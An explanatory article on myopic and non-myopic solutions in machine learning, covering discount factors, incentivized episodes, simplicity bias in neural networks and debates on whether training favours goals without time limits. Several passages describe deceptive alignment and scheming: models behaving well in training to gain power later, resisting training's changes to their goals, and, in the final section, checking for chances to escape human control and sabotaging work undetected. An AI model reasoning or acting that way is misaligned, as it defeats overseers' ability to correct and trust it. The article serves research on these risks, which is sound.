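# Myopic and non-myopic solutions in machine learning: which one training finds and which one performs better

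## What makes a solution myopic, and what it means for another to beat it

A machine-learning model is myopic if it picks each output for its immediate result and gives no weight to what follows. A non-myopic model gives up or prepares something now for the sake of a later result. Researchers apply both terms to robots, game players and language models. A route planner that ignored everything past the next turn would be useless, but some safety researchers would like a powerful assistant that picks each answer only for its immediate result.

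Training does not always produce the kind of solution, myopic or non-myopic, that the designer wanted. It adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model scores well, and many different models can reach the same score. Which one training finds depends partly on the method's inductive bias, which is whatever leads it to one solution over another that fits the data equally well. That bias may favour a non-myopic solution where the designer intended a myopic one, perhaps because the non-myopic one is simpler to describe. In other cases, training finds a simple myopic rule that does badly at the task.

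### Rewards, episodes and horizons

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent acts step by step and receives a number, the reward, after each action. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning, An Introduction*, Sutton and Barto define the agent's aim as maximizing the expected return, which in the simplest case is the sum of the rewards still to come. An episode is a bounded stretch of interaction, such as one play of a game. When it ends, the environment resets and nothing carries over into the next one.

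Where the interaction has no natural end, the return usually shrinks each reward according to its delay:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Gₜ is the return from step t, each R is a reward, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Distant rewards count almost fully when γ is close to 1, and only the next reward counts when γ = 0.

Sutton and Barto's example of a robot that collects empty drink cans shows what the discount factor γ does. The robot's battery is either high or low. On a low battery it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or recharge, which earns nothing. If the battery runs flat, the robot needs rescuing and its reward is −3. Suppose that a search finds 2 cans on average and waiting brings 0.5. Suppose also that one search in five drains a high battery to low, and that one search in five on a low battery leaves the robot stranded. Searching on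 a low battery then has an expected immediate reward of 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.0, against 0.5 for waiting and 0 for recharging. A robot with γ = 0 therefore always searches. In the long run it earns 1.5 per step, while a robot that recharges whenever its battery is low earns about 1.67. With these numbers, recharging becomes the better choice once γ exceeds 5/7, or about 0.71.

The horizon is how far ahead results count. A myopic objective is a training signal with a short horizon, which scores each output only by its immediate result or only by results within one episode. The word "myopic" is therefore unclear unless the horizon is stated, and writers on the subject use at least three. For a language model, the horizon may end at the next token (a word or fragment of a word) or extend to later tokens. For an agent such as the can-collecting robot, it may end at the current step or extend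 to later steps in the same episode. For any system, it may end with the episode or extend beyond it. A chess program that gives up its queen to win twelve moves later is non-myopic over steps, but it is myopic over episodes if it would never lose one game on purpose to win the next.

It can be hard to tell where an episode ends. Carlsmith (2023), in *Two concepts of an "episode"*, part of his longer report *Scheming AIs*, distinguishes the "intuitive episode", a unit that seems natural, such as a game or a conversation with a chatbot, from the "incentivized episode", the period over which training actively punishes a model for failing to plan. If training ran from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode could not be longer than six months, because nothing that happened later affected any update to the model. It could be much shorter than six months, but it could also be longer than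 the designer supposes. For example, someone who called a single next-token prediction an episode would overlook that training can reward a language model for computation at one token that helps it predict later ones.

One commenter on the post called the idea of an incentivized episode confused, and Carlsmith admits that its boundaries are hard to define. A model whose goal extends past the episode can earn more reward within it, for example when a supervisor gives reward now for actions that look likely to be profitable later. He still counts such a goal as extending beyond the episode, because the later consequences never influence training's adjustments to the model.

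In an example from the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety, a reinforcement-learning system collects stamps and is rewarded each evening for the number it collected that day. Planning within the day can raise this reward. For example, the system might write to dealers in the morning and get answers in the afternoon. Preparing for tomorrow doesn't raise tonight's reward, so the objective is myopic at the horizon of one day. Two different systems could do equally well on this objective: one that tries to collect as many stamps as possible by tonight, and one that tries to collect as many as possible with no time limit and would give up ten today for a hundred next week. Their daily rewards look the same as long as training never offers that kind of trade.

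### Myopic training and myopic models

Xu and Hubinger (2021), in *Open Problems with Myopia*, describe the gap between the two collectors by distinguishing reward, which the training environment gives the agent, from utility, which the agent is internally trying to maximize. They use "myopia" to mean a property of the agent's cognition, and write that myopic training might produce it but is not sufficient. They call an agent "time-limited myopic" when it has a "time discount rate of zero", which in the notation above means γ = 0. Carlsmith gives a parallel case in which a model trained to get as many gold coins as possible within ten minutes learns to want gold coins over all time. A model with that goal might get just as much reward in training, or it might get somewhat less and keep the goal anyway, because training doesn't optimize reward perfectly.

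People want myopic models mainly because they worry about deception. A deceptively aligned model has goals its designers would reject and behaves well during training so that it can pursue those goals later. It gives up something now for influence later, and a model that never makes that exchange has no reason to deceive. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, which proposes a decision procedure for such a model, adds that nobody has a precise definition of deception and that people may be unable to detect it in a system cleverer than they are. Ruling out all long-range planning forbids more than necessary, but a designer might at least be able to specify that restriction.

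Xu and Hubinger use an imaginary button to test whether an agent that cares only about the present episode will act myopically. Pressing the button gives the agent +1 reward in this episode and −10 in the next. An agent with no concern for the next episode should press. Refraining gives up 1 now to avoid losing 10 later, which is the same structure as deception, so the designer wants an agent that reliably presses. Yet an agent that cares only about the present episode may still refrain. It may reason that its predecessor thought as it does, so that if it presses, its predecessor pressed too. It would then expect a total of 1 − 10 = −9 if it presses and 0 if it refrains. An agent may also refrain because it is unsure of its own position in time. Suppose that pressing instead takes 10 from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that sees more than a 10 per cent chance that it is past that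 step expects to lose more than the 1 it gains.

Behaviour alone doesn't show whether a model is myopic either. An agent could pursue the goal "do not press the button" without considering the future. Xu and Hubinger point out that any sequence of actions fits some myopic utility function, so knowing that a model is myopic never guarantees that it is safe. They expect the worst versions of this problem to be rare in practice, because a goal such as "do well at training" seems more complicated than most reasonable training objectives.

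Myopia also makes an agent less capable. The agent in *LCDT* treats its action as having no influence on the decisions of any other agent, including its later self. This removes its motive to manipulate a supervisor, but also keeps it from asking a human to open a door, because it assumes the request would have no effect.

### A short-sighted model of a far-sighted person

The definition is hardest to apply when a model imitates someone who plans. To predict what a good investor will do this morning, a model may have to work out what the investor expects over the next ten years. Defenders of the concept still call the imitator myopic, because it works out the investor's ten-year plan only to get the present answer right. In Xu and Hubinger's version, such an imitator would never imitate badly now to make its later task easier. For example, it would not give a human a simple plan so that the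 human's later actions would be easier to imitate.

*LCDT* turns this into a test. An agent must copy a human's choice in a series of rounds, and in every round but the last it knows what the human will choose. If the agent gets all the earlier rounds wrong, the human copies the agent in the last one, where the reward for a match outweighs the earlier losses. Otherwise the human chooses at random in the last round. The far-sighted strategy is to fail on purpose until then. A myopic imitator copies correctly in every earlier round, however far-sighted the human is, so it can only guess in the last. But it is no safer than the human it imitates, because if that human schemes, a faithful imitator will take the same actions.

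In *Steering Behaviour* (2022), Murphy and a co-author looked for non-myopia in OpenAI's language models. They call a language model non-myopic if it can make a worse prediction of the next token to reduce its total loss, the measure of its error, over several tokens. In each of 1,088 test prompts, they asked a model to choose at random between an abusive answer and a helpful one, each with a neutral label such as "A" or "B". They recorded only how likely the model was to produce each label. The original GPT-3 models showed almost no preference, but three of the four InstructGPT models, versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned further to follow instructions, leaned towards the helpful answer's label.

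The letter "A" is not offensive by itself, so the pair first took this as a sign that the models were looking ahead to the abuse that would follow. They then realized that a myopic model could do the same. It might penalize the letter because it appears next to abusive text in the prompt, without considering what comes next.

Commenters on the post debated what would count as evidence. One noted that to choose between "a" and "an", a model has to infer the noun that follows. GPT-3 preferred "a" when the unnamed animal was a tiger, which the commenter took as planning. Murphy replied that this was still myopic in the relevant sense, because inferring the noun improved the prediction of the article itself. The model did not predict the article less accurately in order to predict the noun better.

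Another commenter thought the concept had become too unclear to use. The example was three hypothetical models that all avoid words likely to lead to something offensive. The first has a prompt describing an AI that never says anything offensive, the second learned through further training to behave as if that prompt were there, and the third was rewarded at the end of each conversation for staying polite. Murphy was inclined to call the first myopic and the third non-myopic, but the commenter saw no difference in the models' behavior and thought the label should apply to all three or to none. Another participant said that myopia in language models seemed "more like a compelling metaphor than a useful technical concept". In his view, short-sightedness within a sentence need not correspond to short-sightedness over the periods that matter for real actions.

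The objection is strong where a model only predicts text that someone else has already written. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. A model with perfect next-token probabilities therefore has perfect probabilities for the whole passage, and it can't improve its predictions of later tokens by predicting the next one less accurately. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (2023) makes the related point that during ordinary training on human text, a language model's outputs don't affect the data it sees, so it can gain nothing by trying to influence that data.

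The distinction between myopic and non-myopic solutions matters when a model's capacity is limited or when its outputs change what comes next. A model with limited capacity may use computation at one token to prepare something useful only at a later token, and an agent can accept a loss of 1 now to avoid a loss of 10 later. A workable test for non-myopia is whether a model would accept a worse result within a stated horizon, or do work that is useless within it, for a gain beyond it.

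*Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) identifies a direction in the internal activity of the language model Qwen3-32B that separates short-term from long-term answers. Pushing the activity one way or the other along that direction shifts the model's choices toward the short term or the long term. The paper studies the preferences a model expresses when asked to choose between sooner and later, which is a separate matter from whether the model gives up accuracy on one token for the sake of another.

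### Two ways for one solution to beat another

A non-myopic solution can beat a myopic one in two senses. Training may select it, which depends on the training signal and the inductive bias, or it may do the designer's task better. The solution that training selects may not be the one that does the task better, either because the training signal is an imperfect proxy for the task or because two solutions earn the same reward in training but behave differently afterwards. A non-myopic solution can therefore win in both senses, in either one alone, or in neither.

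| | Task done well | Task done badly |
|---|---|---|
| **Training selects a myopic solution** | A stamp collector gathers all it can each day, and its owner wants exactly that. | A robot paid for immediate cans never recharges, and keeps getting stranded. |
| **Training selects a non-myopic solution** | A robot gives up a step to recharge, and finds more cans over the week. | A stamp collector with no time limit does well in training, then neglects each day's stamps to gain control of next year's supply. |

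The column depends on both what the designer wants and what the model does. If the robot's owner needs the floor clear for visitors in five minutes, the trip to the charger is a failure. If the stamp collector's owner wanted the largest collection in ten years, and chose the evening count only because it was easy to measure, the collector that maximizes only today's count may be the disappointing one.

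## How learning algorithms favour simple solutions

The two stamp collectors earn the same reward every evening, so the reward alone can't explain why training would produce one and not the other. The usual explanation is that, among solutions that fit the training data equally well, neural networks tend to learn simple ones. Whether that favours a myopic or a non-myopic model depends on which is simpler, and people measure simplicity in several ways.

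### What "simple" can mean

One measure of simplicity is description length, the number of bits needed to write a solution in a fixed language. Its idealised form is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. No algorithm can compute this in general, so researchers approximate it, for example by measuring how much a compression method shrinks the output.

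Description length also depends on the language, since a task that takes one line in Python may take a page in machine code. Theorists often ignore this because a translator of fixed length can convert programs from one language to another, so the choice of language adds at most a constant. Carlsmith says it isn't clear to him when that constant matters. He often prefers to count how many parameters, or adjustable numbers, a network uses to carry out an algorithm. Parameters are limited, so an algorithm that uses fewer leaves more for other work that earns reward.

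A different measure is the share of parameter space that implements a solution. Each setting of a network's parameters makes it compute a function, which is a rule that gives an output for each input. A function's share is the probability that the network computes it when every parameter is set at random. This share is large if the function requires only a few parameters to be fixed and leaves the rest free to vary, because many settings then produce it.

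A third measure of simplicity is how much computation a solution needs. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, distinguishes a prior that penalizes program length from a "circuit prior", which penalizes circuit size, and a "speed prior", which penalizes running time. A prior here is the probability a solution has before any data arrive.

These measures can rank the same two solutions differently. For example, suppose a town has 1,000 junctions, each with four roads of equal length leading to other junctions, and two programs each give the first turn on the shortest route between any two junctions. The first program stores the map and searches it. The map takes about 40,000 bits (1,000 junctions, four roads each, 10 bits to name the junction at the far end), and the search procedure might add a few thousand. The second program stores the correct first turn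 for every pair of junctions, which takes about 2 million bits.

The searching program is more than forty times shorter, but it may have to visit all 1,000 junctions to answer one question, while the table needs a single look-up. The search is therefore simpler when measured by description length, but not when measured by the amount of computation. Share of parameter space doesn't distinguish the two programs, because they compute the same function. One could instead count the parameter settings that carry out each algorithm, but the result would depend on the network. A network without loops has to lay out each step of the search separately, which may use up many parameters.

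Like the searching program, programs that plan ahead are often short to write down but slow to run. A bias towards short descriptions may therefore favour planning ahead, while a bias towards programs that need little computation would work against it.

Carlsmith also warns against calling a solution simple just because it has a high prior probability. In his example, "the murderer is a man" would count as simpler than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" only because more suspects fit it. If "simple" meant "has a large share of parameter space", random networks would favour simple functions by definition. The claim is informative only if a function's share of parameter space correlates with an independent measure of simplicity, such as description length.

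### What networks compute before and after training

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) tested that claim in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. They used a network small enough for them to count its functions, with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The researchers sampled up to ten billion random parameter settings and recorded which function each one produced.

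Some functions came up again and again, though the sample would almost certainly have contained no repeats if every function had been equally likely. A function's probability was roughly inversely proportional to its rank. Extending that curve to all the functions gives a range of about 39 orders of magnitude between the most and least probable, of which the sample itself could show only about ten.

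The frequent functions were also simple by an independent measure. The researchers wrote each function's 128 outputs as a string and measured its Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is low when the string repeats itself. The results followed a bound from algorithmic information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here P(f) is the probability that random parameters produce the function f, K(f) is its approximate complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the network. Each extra bit of complexity divides the upper bound on P(f) by 2^a. Other complexity measures gave similar results, including the size of the smallest logical expression for the function and how easily a small change in the input changes the output. These measures correlate but differ in which regularities they capture. The researchers leave open which one best captures regularity in the real world.

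Networks are trained before they are used, so the next question is whether training keeps the bias. The standard training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on a small random batch of examples. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment until each one made no errors on its training examples, then recorded how each network labelled a set of new examples. For comparison, they estimated how often random parameters that fit the training examples would give the same labels.

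The two probabilities agreed closely for several kinds of network, on data such as handwritten digits and film reviews. Functions that fit the training data perfectly could differ in probability by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and SGD mostly found the few very probable ones. Changing the optimizer or batch size made small differences. The researchers concluded that the bias comes mainly from the way parameters map to functions, and only secondarily from SGD. Their experiments covered only tasks with two possible labels, and they had to approximate the random-sampling probabilities by treating the networks as extremely wide.

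### Recent evidence and its limits

In the early studies, nobody could weaken the simplicity bias to test its effect. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) did so in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* by spreading the initial parameters more widely, which weakens the bias in networks with tanh units. They trained such networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the other 64. With the weaker bias, the networks did much worse when the function they had to learn was simple. When the function was very complex, networks with either level of bias did badly.

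The weakly biased network still gave the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times the average probability. But the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K, so the complex functions were together more probable than the simple ones. In the strongly biased network, each function's probability fell with complexity about as fast as the number of functions grew, so every level of complexity had a similar total probability.

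The strongly biased network also typically learned a function simpler than the target. In these experiments, 2⁶⁴ functions fitted the training half perfectly, so the data left plenty of room for simpler alternatives.

The team then predicted how complex the trained networks' functions would be by multiplying the prior probability of each level of complexity by the chance that the best functions at that level would fit the training examples. The predictions matched the main trends across 1,000 training runs. Weakening the bias again made performance worse on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), but these systems were too large for the same calculation.

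The 2025 study addresses why large networks generalize at all, not what makes one network better than another. Mingard and colleagues think that much of the recent progress in systems such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimizer adds to the simplicity bias present at the start. They also note that too strong a bias makes complex functions hard to find. Their results are good evidence for a simplicity bias in small classifiers, but weaker evidence about which of two goals a large language model would acquire.

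Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) report in *Binarized neural networks converge toward algorithmic simplicity* that training itself moves networks towards simplicity. They studied networks whose parameters can take only two values, and present the result as support for the idea that learning is a form of compression.

### Whether the order of training matters more

Simplicity would be a poor guide to which solution training finds if the outcome depended mainly on what a network learned first. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of the training process. When path dependence is high, a rule learned early can block a better one, because once the early rule handles most cases correctly, little error remains to push the network towards the alternative. A model that first learned to maximise immediate reward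 might then keep doing so even though a far-sighted rule would earn more.

Where path dependence is low, later training can remove structure that formed early. This may happen in "grokking", when a network that has memorized its training examples suddenly begins to generalize after much more training. The post takes no firm position on which view is right.

Commenters on the post disagreed about how path-dependent training is. One would bet strongly on "basically no path dependence" for most current network designs, because training gives such repeatable results. Another noted that induction heads, parts of a language model that help it continue a repeated pattern, appear suddenly and at about the same point in training across a range of model sizes. On the other side, a commenter cited research on "ossification", in which earlier training makes a network worse at learning from new data.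 Another noted that reinforcement-learning runs often end quite differently when only the random seed changes. This commenter added that low path dependence is harder to establish than high, because it requires showing that two models behave alike on practically every input. One of the post's authors agreed that the answer probably varies from one training process to another.

Training runs can produce different functions even if learning has a simplicity bias. In the 2025 experiments, different random starts led to many different functions, but the spread of outcomes roughly matched the prior's prediction. A better test would change the order in which networks learn things and check whether the spread of outcomes shifts.

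*Same features, different encodings*, a talk to the American Physical Society, describes a related experiment in which networks learned each of three tasks by two routes, grokking and steady improvement. The tasks were recognizing the phases of a simulated magnet, adding numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock, and reading handwritten digits. As the title indicates, both routes produced the same features but encoded them differently. For myopia, the important question is whether such internal differences change what a model does in situations that training never covered.

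*How likely is deceptive alignment?* analyses high-path-dependence and low-path-dependence scenarios separately because nobody understands training's inductive biases well. Carlsmith acknowledges that arguments about the path training takes may be irrelevant if training in effect compares the finished kinds of model directly.

He is sceptical about ignoring the path entirely. If simplicity alone determined a model's goal, and "maximize hydrogen" happened to be the simplest possible long-term goal, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up with that goal even though hydrogen played no part in its training. He finds a goal connected with gold more plausible.

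*Learning Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, notes that networks with identical designs can reach qualitatively different solutions, some memorizing their data and others generalizing. It still lists as an open question which conditions, including the order of the data, reliably lead to each.

### How much data outweighs a shorter description

An idealized Bayesian learner trades simplicity off against fit. It starts with a prior probability for each solution and multiplies it by the probability that the solution assigned to the data. If the prior halves with every extra bit of length, and solution A is k bits shorter than solution B, then the odds before any data arrive are 2^k to 1 in favour of A.

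Now suppose that A fits the data slightly worse. A solution's loss on an example is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer, in units called nats. A loss of 1 nat therefore multiplies the solution's probability by exp(−1), or about 0.37. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) uses the same rule, with a probability proportional to the exponential of minus the total cost. If A loses e more nats than B on each example, then after N examples

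odds of A over B = 2^k × exp(−Ne)

and the two are level when N = k ln 2 / e, where ln 2 is about 0.693.

A lead of 20 bits gives A starting odds of about a million to one. With an excess loss of 0.001 nats per example, the odds change as follows:

| Training examples | Odds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 to 1 for A |
| 5,000 | about 7,100 to 1 for A |
| 10,000 | about 48 to 1 for A |
| about 13,900 | even |
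| 20,000 | about 460 to 1 for B |

Only the total excess loss matters (about 13.9 nats here), not how it is spread over the examples. Suppose A and B give the same answer on all but one example in 10,000, and A's loss is 1 nat higher on that one. The learner then needs about 139,000 examples, of which only about fourteen distinguish the two solutions. A designer who knew where they differed could supply those fourteen directly.

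If A and B never differ in training, e is zero, and the odds stay at 2^k to 1 however large N becomes. The two stamp collectors are an example. Even if training doesn't work like a Bayesian learner, some inductive bias still determines which of the two it finds.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, describe a version of this trade for networks with continuous parameters. They consider a simple solution that the designer doesn't want and a complex one that fits better. Each occupies a region of parameter space, and for large n the region's log-probability after n examples is roughly

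−(nℓ + λ ln n)

apart from a constant that is the same for both. Here ℓ is the solution's loss per example, and λ measures its complexity. The λ of a simple solution is low because its region is broad, so its parameters can vary more without spoiling the fit.

In this version, the simple solution's advantage grows with the logarithm of the number of examples, n, while the penalty for its extra loss grows in proportion to n. With a difference of 2 in λ and an excess loss of 0.001 nats, the learner favours the two solutions equally at about 19,800 examples. If the losses are equal, more data makes the learner favour the simple solution more strongly. The paper also considers the hypothesis that, as training goes on, SGD behaves like a Bayesian learner that sees more and more data. Training might then settle on the simple solution for a while before moving to the one with lower loss, and a designer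 who stopped too early would be left with the simple one.

### Where real training differs

These calculations are illustrations, and real training breaks several of their assumptions. For example, SGD doesn't ordinarily draw solutions according to their probability. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that it can do so approximately if the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, is held at a suitable constant value. The parameters then keep moving around near an optimum, while ordinary SGD shrinks its steps and converges on it. As Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge, the parameters that SGD finds aren't necessarily the most probable ones.

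Nobody knows how many bits it takes to describe a real solution in whatever "language" a network uses, or how heavily the network penalizes each bit. If the constant a in the bound on P(f) were 0.5 and the probabilities followed the bound, a solution that was 20 bits shorter would be favoured by only about a thousand to one, and about 6,900 examples would cancel that advantage.

The calculation also compares only two individual solutions, whereas a designer usually wants to know which kind of solution training will find. If a million versions of the longer solution fitted equally well, their combined probability would roughly equal that of the shorter one from the start.

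The number of examples is also uncertain. The formula assumes that each example provides independent evidence, but training may use the same data many times.

Reinforcement learning measures performance in reward rather than log-probability, so a difference of 0.001 units of reward can't be treated as 0.001 nats. The agent's own actions also determine what data it sees. A can-collecting robot that never tries recharging gets no evidence that recharging increases its reward, however long it trains.

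## Whether a goal without a time limit is simpler

A common argument is that training favours a stamp collector with no time limit over one that counts only today's stamps, because the unlimited goal is shorter to write down. "Collect stamps until 11:59 pm today" is "collect stamps" with a condition added. By the same reasoning, a chatbot might learn "be obedient" instead of separate rules for writing poems and answering questions, because it is shorter and also covers requests that weren't in training.

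Written out in steps, the argument runs:

1. A goal that stops at a certain time needs something that states when it stops.
2. Stating this takes extra bits.
3. In training, the goal without a limit earns as much reward as the goal with one.
4. When two goals earn equal reward, training favours the one with the shorter description.

If all four premises hold, training favours the goal without a limit.

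### Whether a goal needs a stated limit

The goal "collect stamps" has no stated time limit, so on this argument it applies forever. Carlsmith gives the same basic reason to expect goals that outlast an episode. He thinks goals don't come with time limits by default, and that it takes extra work to make a model indifferent to what happens after some point. For example, a model with five minutes to work on a maths problem might learn the goal "solve the problem I've been given", which doesn't restrict the solution's importance to those five minutes.

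Other goals need no time limit because they aren't about results. Carlsmith gives the example of a model whose goal is to answer honestly, regardless of what the answer leads to. This goal doesn't mention time, but it gives the model no reason to influence what happens next week. The stamp goal is different because it concerns how many stamps end up in the collection.

A goal with no time limit may also need an extra part. One stamp a day forever and a hundred stamps a day forever both add up to infinity, so "collect as many as possible" can't rank them. The collector also needs a rule for weighting later stamps, such as a discount factor, and that rule makes the goal's description longer. The formula for the return is shortest when γ = 0, because everything after the next reward drops out. The argument that a goal without a time limit is simpler is therefore stronger when the alternative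 is a goal that stops at the end of the day than when it is a goal that covers only the immediate result.

All of this assumes that the model has a goal. In a discussion of the stamp example, one commenter objected that training might only reinforce whatever behaviour had collected stamps before, without producing anything that estimates future stamps. Another replied that a model that plans would do better because it can adapt to a change before the reward reflects it. Carlsmith describes an intermediate case in which a model starts with a mix of habits and impulses and later reflects on what it "really wants". It might then settle on gold coins over all time, much as some people adopt very long-term aims after studying ethics. He doubts that this comparison tells us much about AI systems, since many people never reflect in this way, and those who do often still choose short-term goals.

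### How many bits a limit costs

A day has 1,440 minutes, so specifying one of them takes log₂ 1,440, or about 10.5 bits. If every extra bit halves a goal's prior probability, the prior odds favour the collector without a limit by 1,440 to 1.

How much complexity a time limit adds to a goal depends on what the model already represents. A collector that plans its day around the evening count probably has a concept of the evening count, and could limit its goal by referring to it. But a model may measure time in units that don't correspond to calendar time. Carlsmith imagines an assistant that learns to finish each task within 100 clicks or keystrokes. This doesn't limit how many hours or days may pass, since a user might wait a week between messages. He thinks such mismatches make goals that outlast the episode more likely, because staying within an episode requires a limit in calendar time.

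Carlsmith estimates the number of bits for a related comparison involving "schemers", models that seek reward during training in order to gain power later for themselves or other AIs. A schemer's goal has to extend beyond the episode, but a model can have such a goal without scheming, so his figures are only indirect evidence about time limits.

He starts from an analysis by Hubinger that adds up the complexity of a model's world knowledge, its method of pursuing goals, and its goal. Hubinger assumes that only the goal differs between a schemer and other models. A schemer can have any of a wide range of goals, including very simple ones, whereas a model that does what its designers want must have one particular goal, which may be complicated.

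Carlsmith first estimates how many fewer parameters a model would need if its goal were simpler. He assumes that a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1 per cent of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, or about a million parameters per concept on average. Even if a schemer's goal took just one parameter, it would need only about a million fewer than a goal that includes honesty, which is roughly a millionth of the model.

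Even that figure is too high, because a schemer needs the concept of honesty anyway to work out what its trainers reward. The relevant figure is the number of extra parameters needed to make an existing concept the goal. To estimate it, Carlsmith supposes that the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, or about 10¹⁵, so a 50-bit label is enough to pick out any of them. At one parameter per bit, using an average concept as the goal instead of the one that needs the fewest parameters adds at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

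Whether 50 bits is a small amount depends on why training favours simplicity. The explanation Carlsmith finds most convincing is that simple algorithms free parameters for other work, in which case 50 parameters out of a trillion hardly matter. But if training favours short descriptions regardless of how many parameters they free, and each extra bit halves the probability, then 50 extra bits reduce it by a factor of about 10¹⁵. Carlsmith mentions this possibility and asks why we should think simplicity counts for so much.

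Frequent use in training may also make a concept easier to adopt as a goal. This would help some long-term goals, but it would also help the goals the designer had in mind, such as the evening count, which comes up every day of the stamp collector's training.

### Whether training treats the two goals alike

The third premise fails if training often lets the collectors give up stamps now for more stamps later, because the collector without a time limit would accept and earn less that evening. In a more elaborate case from Carlsmith, the model with five minutes for a maths problem might spend them writing a letter that urges the world to solve the problem within the next century. If the problem is very hard, the letter could be the best way to get it solved eventually, but the model would get no reward. Even a model that makes no such sacrifice may lose a little reward by spending effort on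 results that come too late to be rewarded.

Designers can also create these choices on purpose. They could offer a model more gold coins later in exchange for fewer now, and train it not to accept. Carlsmith thinks this will often work on a model that doesn't yet have situational awareness, meaning it doesn't understand that it is in training or how training works. A model that does understand could turn down the offer so that training doesn't change its long-term goal.

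A model with the unlimited goal might instead earn more reward within the episode. Carlsmith notes that if this goal is simpler, it might leave the model more capacity to collect coins.

### The 2019 exchange about the horizon

In 2019, several researchers discussed whether gradient descent would remove a long horizon if one appeared. The discussion followed a post by Dai (2019), *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, about a system that only answers questions. In a training episode, nobody sees the system's answer, and an automatic check compares it with a correct answer from an independent source. Dai listed several problems this arrangement doesn't solve, including that training might produce a model whose goal extends beyond its loss in the current episode.

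As an extreme case, a commenter named Ofer described a learning algorithm that replaces all of a model's parameters with random ones whenever the model fails an episode, and otherwise leaves them alone. After a very long run, the algorithm should end up with a model that succeeds in every later episode, if such a model exists. Although each update depends only on the current episode, the algorithm selects for behaviour that helps in future ones.

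Dai answered that gradient descent works differently because it bases each adjustment on the loss in a single episode. It therefore moves away from parameters that raise the loss in that episode, even if they would lower it in later ones. Ofer agreed, but thought that the earlier point might still apply to evolutionary algorithms. Hubinger still found it quite plausible that ordinary training would produce non-myopic agents, because they might be simpler, more natural or easier to find.

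Dai thought this unlikely because an agent would probably have parameters that control how far ahead it looks, such as a discount rate or a planning horizon. Gradient descent could then always lower the loss by making a far-sighted agent a little more short-sighted, until it was fully myopic.

Hubinger replied that reinforcement learning has a discount factor for the steps within an episode but none between episodes, since rewards after an episode ends simply aren't counted. If an agent acts in the real world, where its actions in one episode can affect the next, he thought it would most naturally generalize by applying something like the same discount factor to later episodes. Dai answered that he had been thinking mainly of a question-answering system trained by supervised learning, whose episodes needn't contain several steps. To care about later episodes, such a system would need a separate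 discount factor or horizon, which gradient descent would reduce. He also asked why designers couldn't set the discount factor within episodes to zero as well.

Each of them is right about a different kind of system. Dai's system gives one answer per episode, so training can reduce its horizon to zero without lowering its reward. Foresight does affect the reward of an agent that has to plan within an episode, such as the can-collecting robot. Suppose the robot works shifts of 100 steps, training totals the reward for each shift separately, and the battery's charge carries over to the next shift. Cutting the robot's discount factor to zero would stop it recharging and lower its reward, so training keeps the factor high.

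A robot that applies the same factor to the next shift will also recharge in the last two steps of this one, when searching on a low battery would bring in more before the shift ends. It loses about 0.2 per shift this way, out of a total of about 167, so training penalizes the unlimited goal by only about 0.1 per cent here. The robot can't correct the mistake unless it can tell that the shift is about to end.

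If someone fits a full battery between shifts and the robot knows this, it gains nothing by recharging at the end of a shift. The two goals then lead to the same actions, so the reward favours neither. Dai's argument is limited in the same way. If a longer horizon never changes what a model does, it doesn't change the loss, so gradient descent won't act to shorten it.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, added that most algorithms in use converge at least roughly on maximizing reward per episode. This describes what training optimizes, but it doesn't determine which goal a model has when two goals would both earn the maximum reward. Adding a second stage of selection across episodes, as in meta-learning, can also favour far-sighted models.

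Dai later added that there are many other ways training can fail to give a model the intended goal. He thought researchers should probably look for a general solution instead of trying to prevent each kind of failure separately.

### Whether the bias applies to goals

The experiments that support a simplicity bias measured the outputs of small networks, not their goals. One explanation for the bias is that real-world patterns tend to be simple, so a method that favors simple patterns makes better predictions. Carlsmith points out that this explanation doesn't carry over easily to goals, because a goal isn't a prediction that can turn out true or false. Training might still favor simple goals, but this would mean that a bias useful for making predictions also affects goals, where it doesn't have the same use.

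The length of a goal in English is also a poor guide to its length inside a network. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger describes training a network to separate blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another, then swapping the colours. Sorting by colour and sorting by shape both fit the training data perfectly, and each rule takes one word to name, but he says that networks always sort by colour. This supports the idea that an inductive bias can consistently favour one of two rules that fit the data equally well. It also means that the few extra words in "until 11:59 pm today" don't show which of the stamp collectors training would favour.

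### The cost of extra reasoning

A model with a simpler goal may have to do more reasoning. Carlsmith notes that a schemer has to work out that earning reward now serves its long-term goal and check from time to time whether it could escape human control. If it also sabotages its work, it has to avoid detection.

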